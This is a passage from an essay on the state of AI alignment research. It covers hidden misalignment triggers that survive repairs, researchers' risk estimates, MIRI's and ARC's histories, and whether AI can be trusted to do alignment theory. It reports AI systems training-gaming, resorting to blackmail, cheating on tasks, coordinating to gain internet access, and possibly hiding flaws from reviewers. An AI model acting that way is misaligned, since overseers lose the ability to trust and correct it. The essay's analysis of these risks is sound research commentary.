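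Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, checked whether such repairs remove the problem or only hide it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned two models on the mixture. With 20% insecure code, they found:

| Instructions to the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the standard test) | below 0.4% misaligned | below 2.1% misaligned |
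| Write the answer as a piece of Python code | 22.3% | 31.2% |

The questions were the same in both rows and had nothing to do with programming. Only the format of the answer resembled the bad examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. A model trained on them gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

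Later training on good examples had the same weakness. After 10,000 such examples, models that passed the standard test could still be misaligned when a prompt looked like code. Inoculation prompting also left triggers, including instructions with the opposite meaning to the original one. The triggers were weaker when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the method. Dubiński and colleagues still think all three repairs may be worth using, because they also reduced misalignment when a trigger was present.

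These models behave much like the pair $f$ and $g$, which are identical on familiar cases and differ on new ones. The standard questions couldn't reveal the difference, and the researchers found it because they knew what the bad training data looked like. Looking inside the model can sometimes give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the pattern associated with malicious characters grow when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. But they had already learned what that pattern meant from openly misaligned models.

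### Why some researchers are less worried

Experiments like these have not made all researchers more pessimistic. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in Transformer, reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough. He argues that models learn human values from their training text, and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to learn from repeated failures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods for overseeing stronger models have worked better than he expected.

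Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, was also positive about current models in November 2025. He has an unusually useful record, because in early 2024 he had put odds on three ways in which training might lead to catastrophe:

| Route to misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5%, since it hasn't happened |
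| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, in forms that are easy to spot |
| Long tasks in the real world produce an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Hardly tested, and still his main worry |

The misaligned characters seen so far often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning. Hubinger expects this to change. He thinks today's models are playing an AI from fiction when they resort to blackmail. As models become more capable, training may instead favour their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned superintelligence would hide its intentions well.

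He worries most about tasks such as running a company for years. Success at these tasks depends on gaining money and influence, so training would reward an agent for seeking them. If the agent then behaved well only to protect its own long-term goals, training would no longer affect those goals, and they could drift in any direction.

Hubinger also says that developers haven't yet faced the central problem of overseeing a system smarter than they are, because people can still read what a model did and judge it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

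### Christiano's assessment in 2026

In August 2026 Christiano gave a harsher verdict on current models, saying that they are not aligned with human intent. He and Hubinger may disagree partly because they are considering different behaviour. Christiano was thinking of models that take unwanted actions to succeed at a task, or to appear to succeed. Developers can penalise such actions, but he fears that this may only teach a model to avoid the penalty. Researchers call the general pattern training-gaming. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines it, a model is training-gaming when it understands its situation and tailors its behaviour to satisfy the training process. The CoinRun agent was not training-gaming, because it had no understanding that it was in training.

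Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds, each with its own way of failing:

| Kind of research | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and shaping how models generalise | Inoculation prompting | Very capable models may turn to training-gaming however developers train them |
| Preventing harmful behaviour | Monitoring a model's actions | People may be unable to recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out |
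| Detecting misalignment | Tests and inspection of a model's internals | Developers may find the problem and have no good response |

He thinks methods of the same kind are likely to fail together, so having many of them gives less protection than it seems. This helps explain why he puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI as high as 20–30%. The figure doesn't include cases where the methods could have worked but developers applied them badly, which he also considers quite possible.

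Christiano now thinks that the scientific study of how models behave should make up the large majority of alignment work, and he says he underrated it in his 2016 essay on prosaic AI.

### Which predictions held up

The theorists were right that a correct reward doesn't determine what a system will pursue. For his worst-case argument, Christiano needed only the possibility of a goal like "keep the picture", but the CoinRun agents showed that such goals also arise in practice, without anyone searching for a bad case. The gripper confirmed that training can produce behaviour that fools the people who provide the reward. MIRI and Christiano also agreed that patching one bad result tends to produce another. Conditional misalignment is a milder version of this problem, in which the same failure remains in situations the test doesn't cover.

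Other results fit the theory badly. Language models have learned from text much of what Soares feared a system would be slow to learn about people's values. His warning that understanding people doesn't guarantee serving them fits the results better. After further training on a few thousand examples of bad car advice, one model recommended robbing banks, though the training presumably didn't erase what it had learned about people's disapproval of robbery.

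Yudkowsky's claim that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything concerns far stronger optimisation than these experiments use. It doesn't describe today's fine-tuning, since Wang and colleagues trained models on correct advice without making them egregiously misaligned. Surprisingly, misaligned language models tend to behave like stock villains, whereas the older thought experiments featured alien goals, such as filling the world with tiny smiling machines. Human text evidently has a strong influence on how these models go wrong, at least while most of their training consists of predicting it.

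The most important prediction for both programmes is that judging and retraining will fail once people can't recognise a bad result. In all these experiments, the researchers could tell good behaviour from bad because they knew where the coin was, which advice was wrong and which programs cheated. Experimenters can't count failures they don't recognise, and tests of ELK have the same limitation. Hubinger's answer is to build models with a known flaw and see whether a method can find or remove it without being given the answer. Researchers can then measure the method's success, but a planted flaw may not resemble one that would arise by itself in a more capable system.

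Christiano doubts the hope, common among experimenters, that when current methods start to fail, the failures will show how to replace them. He thinks a model that breaks into a company's computers for a better score differs only in scale from one that would try to take over a government. If he is right, researchers have already seen the kind of failure they need to solve, and a larger one would teach them little.

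## People, money and institutions

If researchers have already seen the kind of failure they need to solve, they could start looking for a solution now, but few are looking for one in theory. Until the mid-2010s, MIRI was one of very few groups doing technical work on the risks of advanced AI, and its work was theoretical, so theory made up a large part of a tiny field. Experimental work then grew so quickly that theory's share would have shrunk even if every theorist had stayed, but theorists also lost their main employer.

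### From outreach to mathematics

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When he looked into this, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It then spent years on outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

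By early 2013 MIRI had handed over the conference and moved its rationality training to a separate organisation. This left research as its main activity, and it decided to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) divided the open problems into clearly stated mathematical ones, such as the Löbian obstacle, and philosophical ones that nobody could yet state clearly. It chose the mathematical ones partly because a mathematician can work on a clear problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it. Small workshops were also cheap, at about \$5,000 each. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of MIRI's leaders gave the blunter reason that nobody else was going to make technical progress.

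The agent foundations agenda followed in late 2014. In 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend about half its research time on machine learning, but within a year it had turned most of its attention to work outside both areas.

### A review by sceptical funders

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research (since renamed Coefficient Giving), reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. MIRI chose five recent results it considered particularly good. Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics. MIRI presented the fifth result, logical induction, in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, one of the funder's staff. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

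The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the clear exception of one paper on programs that prove things about their own reasoning. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

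The graduate-student comparison covers a narrow sample. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and it wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have co-written. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. A bad verdict would therefore fit either case and count little against MIRI. Open Philanthropy, however, knew of no better test. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which Open Philanthropy took as a possible sign that he understood it better.

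Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$500,000, after considering \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave something partly because it doubted its own judgement and partly to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. The grant was still MIRI's largest to date (MIRI, 2016).

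After a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very positive review of logical induction, Open Philanthropy renewed its support early and increased it to \$3.75 million over three years. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, according to the grant notice, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. It later gave a further \$2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

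| Year | MIRI's spending | Main work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | \$1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2020 | About \$7.7 million | Private engineering-heavy research, with agent foundations alongside |
| 2025 | About \$7.1 million | Policy and public communication |

MIRI therefore had far more money after the unflattering review than before it. It later moved away from theory while spending nearly as much as at its peak.

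### Research behind closed doors

The other approach was a set of ideas that Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein had for building software to test their intuitions. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for an alternative to training by gradient descent, based on new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and alignable from the start. MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual type of mathematician, but it now thought good engineers could speed up the work too. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) described MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI.

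MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results, mainly because it worried that a good theory of alignable optimisation might help people build more capable AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computation faster, so publishing it would have been safe. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Nobody could tell in advance which one a new idea about alignment would resemble. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private, because they didn't have to consider an idea's dangers before exploring it.

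MIRI expected this to have serious drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit people, get criticism from outsiders, and show donors what they were paying for. Soares thought the loss to other researchers was small, since people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He also complained that AI had no venue for reporting that researchers used to be confused about something and are now slightly less confused. Hiring was slow. MIRI wanted ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser.

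In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) he says he doesn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI published so little of the research. Keeping the work private may have prevented some harm, but it also meant that other researchers learned very little from one of the most expensive attempts at a new foundation for AI.

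Soares used the phrase "largely failed" about MIRI's private programme, though people sometimes quote it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Agent foundations continued alongside the private programme, and MIRI picked out two pieces of theory, Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world.

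### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better technical plan and didn't find one it believed in. Then ChatGPT appeared, and politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its January 2024 strategy statement ranked policy first, communication second and research third. The main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

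MIRI based its strategy in large part on how soon it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years. One staff member published a dissent alongside the strategy, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and should produce technical work that regulators could use.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work and said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, no longer expected this kind of research to yield significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the team as a separately funded group under its legal umbrella, as it did with AI Impacts, but decided against it.

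One reader of that announcement asked why an organisation campaigning for more time wouldn't support the people who would use it. A pause is worth much less if nobody does the research it makes room for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI would still sponsor some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. He thought it was good that agent foundations work existed. Someone who was helping the team find a new home at first considered the split a bad mistake, but came to think the researchers would be better off raising their own money than working for an organisation with no hope in what they did.

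The change was hard on the researchers. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on applying for grants and jobs. He opened an account on Patreon, a website where the public can pay for someone's work through small monthly payments.

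By late 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communication and a team studying how governments could monitor and halt AI development. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI also ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of \$6 million. Its updates in autumn 2026 covered policy memos, free copies of the book and a new channel for AI news. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research of its own. Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications team in 2024, left MIRI early in 2026 to study natural abstractions with Wentworth, and was waiting to hear whether she would get a grant.

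### Christiano's route through government

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 to found ARC. ARC started a team to test models for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 the team became METR, an independent evaluator. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and expected it to grow rapidly over the following months. Jacob Hilton continued as ARC's head of research. Christiano still spent a day a week at the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

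By November Christiano had also joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. The board seat gives a theorist some say over a leading developer, which MIRI never had. It also gives him duties to a company whose safety he may want to criticise.

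Christiano and MIRI's leaders all think dangerous AI may arrive soon, but they have drawn opposite conclusions about theoretical research. MIRI's leaders think no technical plan is likely to work in time, so they are trying to gain more time. Christiano wants a backup ready in case existing methods fail, so he thinks ARC's research is worth pursuing even though it is unlikely to succeed.

### Where theorists work now

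Most theorists now work in small groups such as ARC and Kosoy's CORAL, or alone on grants. Papers are easier to count than people. One public catalogue of technical safety research has nine headings under theory, with 65 papers between them:

| Heading | Papers |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 |
| Theory of how advanced AI would behave | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 9 |
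| Goals of AI built on unfamiliar hardware | 7 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| Explanations of networks, mainly ARC's approach | 5 |
| Guarantees for safety methods given enough resources | 4 |
| Agents that trust their successors | 4 |

These figures give a rough idea of activity but don't measure effort well, because one of ARC's papers can represent years of work by several people, while someone working alone may write several short papers in a year.

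Theorists have long published on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they get comments within hours but no formal review. Since 2024 they have also had ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that first met in Berkeley. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offers grants of up to £1 million. It invites applications from researchers in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, who can apply without first becoming known on a forum or being hired by MIRI.

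The Alignment Journal is peer-reviewed. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy is one of its senior editors, and its advisers include Christiano, Marcus Hutter and Geoffrey Irving. Its first submissions include a good deal of theory. One paper proves when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if every reviewer is misaligned. Another models how optimising strongly for an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe, and recommends designs like the quantilizer.

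Universities have also started to teach the subject. *About This Course* (2024) counted only five regular alignment courses that major universities had ever offered, four of them very recent. The course it describes spent roughly half its time on practical methods for language models. Elad Hazan's page *Teaching* lists a Princeton seminar from autumn 2023 that included game theory. Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course two years later, and his head teaching assistant urges other universities to copy it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Barak asks students to be proficient with proofs, probability and information theory (*CS 2881R*, 2025). Students with that background could do theoretical work, but they will probably find more jobs in experimental work.

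### Why theory's share fell

Weak results are the most obvious explanation for why MIRI gave up most of its research, and the 2016 review supports it. Lack of money can't explain the decision, because MIRI's income rose after that review. At least at MIRI, disappointing results and short timelines were parts of a single judgement, since its leaders lost hope by comparing slow progress with the time they expected to have before dangerous AI. A programme that needs 30 more years looks reasonable to someone who expects dangerous AI in 40 years and hopeless to someone who expects it in nine, even if its results are the same.

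Christiano's return to ARC shows that short timelines don't have to push people out of theory. They do when people think theory is slow and something else might work sooner. Deep learning gave most researchers that alternative. Someone can now fine-tune a model and measure the result in an afternoon, while a theorist may wait years to find out whether a definition was useful. Deep learning also made it less likely that anyone would build the first very capable AI from MIRI's principles. This hurt agent foundations more than Christiano's programme, which had assumed machine learning from the start. Yet ARC stayed small too, so the attraction of fast experiments probably matters more than whether a theory correctly assumed how AI would develop.

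AI companies also hired people who might otherwise have worked on theory. Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI in 2020 and now works at Anthropic. But at MIRI he was already comparing ways to align machine-learning systems, so companies may have drawn in people whose interests had already changed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI generally wasn't drawing researchers away from the top laboratories, which suggests that MIRI and the laboratories were recruiting rather different people.

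Theorists depended on a few people's opinions because they published on forums or not at all. When MIRI chose mathematics in 2013, it hoped that academics would take an interest. In 2016 Open Philanthropy still had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to judge the work, and in 2017 one enthusiastic review from a respected outsider helped to raise its grant to MIRI from \$500,000 to \$3.75 million. By 2018 MIRI had decided that explaining itself to a wide audience was a poor use of time. In 2024 two people's loss of hope was enough to end the agent foundations team's place at MIRI.

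Regular peer review would make theorists less dependent on luck of this kind, but it needs people who can follow the mathematics and are willing to check it. The Alignment Journal lists four papers as under review, which need nine reviewers in total and so far have three.

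## Whether the theory can be left to AI systems

The shortage of people who can do and check alignment theory would matter much less if AI systems could take over the work. In 2026, AI began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Anyone planning a career in theory-first research now has to consider whether AI will solve the field's problems first.

### The argument for delegation

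In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) says he doesn't expect current alignment methods to work on a superintelligence that results from AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. He still supports research on those methods because they only have to work until AI can come up with something better. People have worked on alignment theory for years without getting close to a solution, but they also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which AI then proved while aligned only by current methods and without doing much harm. Halberstadt thinks AI might be able to solve alignment within a couple of generations, and that people could then check the solution before trusting it.

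The evidence from mathematics is very strong. The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

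This was one of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Ninety of the problems were among the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. They estimate that the computation for each result cost roughly \$100 to \$1,000.

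Some of this work is more than brute force. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls a trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model had used it in two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". A few years ago people mocked language models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers, so it is risky to predict that AI will never do conceptual work.

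According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), however, Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Halberstadt also wants theorists to break alignment down into concrete areas of mathematics that people can hand to stronger models, although he suspects that later models may be good at this too.

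### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still had to check the definitions after Alpöge's announcement. This didn't take them long, because mathematicians had agreed for generations on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

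Other problems had to be made precise before anyone could solve them. The mathematician Paul Erdős stated some of his open problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who collected them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

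In alignment, the statement is the hard part. Suppose developers ask an AI to design a guard for the vault and to prove that it never reports a missing diamond as safe. They want a proof that in every situation $s$,

$$\text{the guard reports "safe" in } s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the diamond is in the vault in } s.$$

The AI needs a formal definition of the right-hand side, and might use one based on the camera:

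$$\text{the guard reports "safe" in } s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the picture shows the diamond in } s.$$

Even if a proof of the second statement passed every checker, the guard would still have the goal "keep the picture". Anyone who read the definition would notice the problem, because the definition mentions a camera. They would find it much harder to judge a thousand-line definition of "what the user intends" that has to apply to systems more intelligent than its readers.

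The length of the proof matters much less. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody has to read the proof to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Developers could likewise rely on an alignment theorem with an unreadable proof, provided they understood the theorem.

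AI can invent new mathematical objects. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found that the proof used a completely new and bizarre code, which she called "alien craziness". The code's strangeness does no harm, because the code appears only inside the proof and people had stated the conjecture long before. If an AI invented a definition of "aligned", the definition would be part of the theorem itself, so people would have to understand it.

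Mathematicians can also test a new definition by whether it helps them prove something they already wanted to prove. Alignment researchers don't yet have an exact statement of what they want, but they can test a definition by its consequences, and AI systems that can prove things quickly should help a great deal with this. For example, utility indifference seemed to remove an agent's reasons to interfere with its off switch, until Soares and colleagues found that the agent would build an arm to press the switch after bad luck. An AI that could derive hundreds of such consequences overnight would give theorists feedback at a speed they have rarely had, and would expose many bad definitions before anyone had spent years on them. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a definition was right, since somebody still has to decide which consequences are acceptable.

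### Relying on a researcher that might deceive

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein expected AI to take over much of computer science, and chose problems they thought people couldn't safely hand over to it.

One concern was deception. An automated engineer could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, and almost any goal would give it a reason to improve it. It wouldn't have the same reason to make itself easier to correct. If it had an incentive to manipulate its programmers, they couldn't safely let it work on any problem in AI, including how to remove that incentive.

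The other reason would apply even to an honest AI. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to an ideal reasoner. Before probability theory existed, a person could only have asked it to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have had no clear standard for judging its answer.

Soares and Fallenstein thought people could leave some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems whose research they could trust enough. They wanted to concentrate on what people would need to know to build the first such system. Their disagreement with Halberstadt is therefore about how much people have to understand before they delegate.

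Machine-checked proofs weaken the argument from deception. A sound checker will reject any proof of a false theorem, and people can verify some counterexamples by calculation, so they can use these results without trusting the AI that produced them. But a dishonest AI could still hide a flaw it had noticed, or suggest a definition that suits its own goals. People would also have to trust it if it reported that it had searched for a story in which an alignment method fails and found none. This matters for Christiano's programme, where a method passes only when nobody can think of such a story.

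Reliable checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and obtained 372 results, or about 9%. Suppose an AI produced 4,000 proposals for aligning superintelligence, of which 372 were sound, and human reviewers accepted all the sound ones and a tenth of the others. They would accept

$$372 + 0.1 \times 3{,}628 \approx 372 + 363 = 735$$

proposals, and about half of these would be wrong. If the AI became more persuasive and reviewers accepted half of the unsound proposals, 83% of those they accepted would be wrong. Redwood Research's argument that AI has improved faster at making its work look good than at doing good work suggests that this could happen.

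The events of summer 2026 fit both sides of the argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post that shares its title with the book, describes swarms of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain internet access. Within a few months, AI also produced some of the best mathematics of the century. In the most important cases a program could check the proofs, so users didn't need to know whether the models cared about the truth. They would need to know this for work that no program could check.

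Halberstadt's plan also depends on timing. AI has to become able to solve alignment before it becomes too capable for current methods to keep it honest:

$$c_{\text{solve}} < c_{\text{break}}.$$

The results in mathematics suggest that $c_{\text{solve}}$ is lower than most theorists would have guessed, at least for the mathematical part of the problem. They provide very little evidence about $c_{\text{break}}$. Asking a model to solve alignment is also a distribution shift, because nobody can grade that work and developers train models mostly on work that people or software can grade.

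Halberstadt predicts that AI companies that can't align their models won't slow down, but will find shortcuts that appear to work and then fail disastrously in new conditions. In the comments on his post, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked whether his argument would still hold if current methods were already shortcuts of this kind. Halberstadt replied that it would fail only if no method were better than another, and that he would support going from 90% to 99% reliability without fully solving the problem. This is a good reason to improve current methods, but it doesn't settle whether the request to solve alignment would fall in the remaining 1%.

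People might not be able to judge an AI's answer even if the AI is honest. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but not on where to live. People would be better able to judge than the dog if theorists could reduce the decision to a few statements that people understand and a computer can prove.

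### What AI has contributed so far

AI has contributed far less to alignment theory than to pure mathematics. Its clearest contribution to alignment theory is an internal OpenAI model's counterexample to ARC's conjecture about cumulative error. People had already stated the conjecture exactly, so they could verify the counterexample and drop the claim. ARC's search for better estimators is similarly suited to AI, because a program can measure an estimator's error on a network.

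Chen and colleagues found that AI agents also did well at reducing measurable failures in existing models. But the researchers chose failures with objective tests, so the agents' success is little evidence of how well AI would do on the central questions of theory.

The October proofs show how uneven AI's work can be when only part of it is easy to score. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, yet Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help. It cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why known impossibility theorems didn't rule this out. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. Such writing is a nuisance in pure mathematics, but it matters more in alignment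 theory, where people need a clear explanation to decide whether the definitions are right.

dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, gives one researcher's view of the overall gain. AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours, but it makes dynomight only about 50% more productive, because it is still bad at other parts of the work. If AI did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, that share would have been a third of the original working time:

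$$\frac{1}{1-\tfrac13} = 1.5.$$

Faster proofs alone could then never raise the gain above 50%. But dynomight expects mathematicians to change how they work, and thinks research could go much faster even with a person still involved. A theorist who can test ten definitions a week instead of two a year will probably choose different problems.

### What has become cheap

*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the tokens needed to solve the ten problems would have cost roughly \$2,000, less than the \$5,000 MIRI used to spend on a small workshop. The model failed on most of the 4,000 problems it was given, but theorists can now afford to have AI try any conjecture they can state exactly. How much this helps depends on how much of their work consists of such conjectures.

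| Programme | Now cheap to attempt | Still expensive |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Proving that a fully specified agent can trust its successor | Defining what would have happened if an agent had acted differently |
| ARC | Proving or refuting a claim about estimators, and improving an estimator | Stating exactly when a diamond is on the screen "for the usual reason" |
| Kosoy's learning theory | Finding a regret bound for a given class of hypotheses | Choosing a class that describes real people and real AI systems |
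| Wentworth's natural abstractions | Proving when one agent's concept determines another's | Finding out which of a network's variables is about the diamond |

AI could in principle handle the items on the right. They take a lot of effort because people can't quickly recognise a good answer, so they can't have a model try 4,000 versions of the question and keep whatever passes.

A recent theorem that Conitzer presents with a large group of colleagues shows how much of the value can lie in the statement. According to an informal version, an assistant can't have all three of these properties:

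1. It helps people with good intentions as much as possible.
2. It doesn't give people with bad intentions as much help as possible.
3. Its advice doesn't depend on who receives it.

An assistant might refuse to list ways to upset a coworker, but give a full list to someone who says they expect a coworker to try to upset *them* and want to be prepared. Anyone can send the second message, so if the assistant gives every sender the same excellent answer, people with bad intentions get it too. The idea is easy to follow once someone has written down the three properties, but it was hard to choose properties that are simple enough to reason about and that developers care about.

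### How long the help would last

Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research, but in August 2026 he argued that this won't make preparation irrelevant and that the theory shouldn't be left until then. He expects emergencies to take up much of people's attention during the extra months or years that current methods might provide. He also thinks AI may still do poor conceptual work that looks good in the short term, and that running thousands of copies won't help much with steps that have to happen one after another. People may also struggle to understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them.

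Christiano doesn't have a plan that avoids delegation, however. By Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. On this view, people should do theory now so that they can ask those systems for something definite and have some way of judging the answer.

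Researchers disagree widely about how long that leaves. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that AI companies will probably automate AI research completely in 2027, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a median date of 2040. If Erdil is right, theorists could have more than a decade to work on definitions with the help of proofs that take very little effort to produce. Kokotajlo's forecast leaves them about a year, which they would probably spend on the few questions they most need to answer before handing over the rest. Short timelines, which people usually take as a reason to give up on theory, also leave less time to work out what to ask an AI for.

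### How theorists have responded

ARC is trying to automate its own research. When Christiano returned, he advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure that ARC hands technical work over to AI as quickly as it can. Its researchers already use AI extensively. ARC's programme is well suited to this because Christiano has tied it to specific technical claims that AI can help to prove or refute. If AI refutes them early, ARC will at least save some time.

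MIRI's leaders have not gone back to theory. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate from August 2026 in which Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as an alignment method and is now chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, making theorems easier to produce won't help much, because the same institutions would have to decide which theorems to trust.

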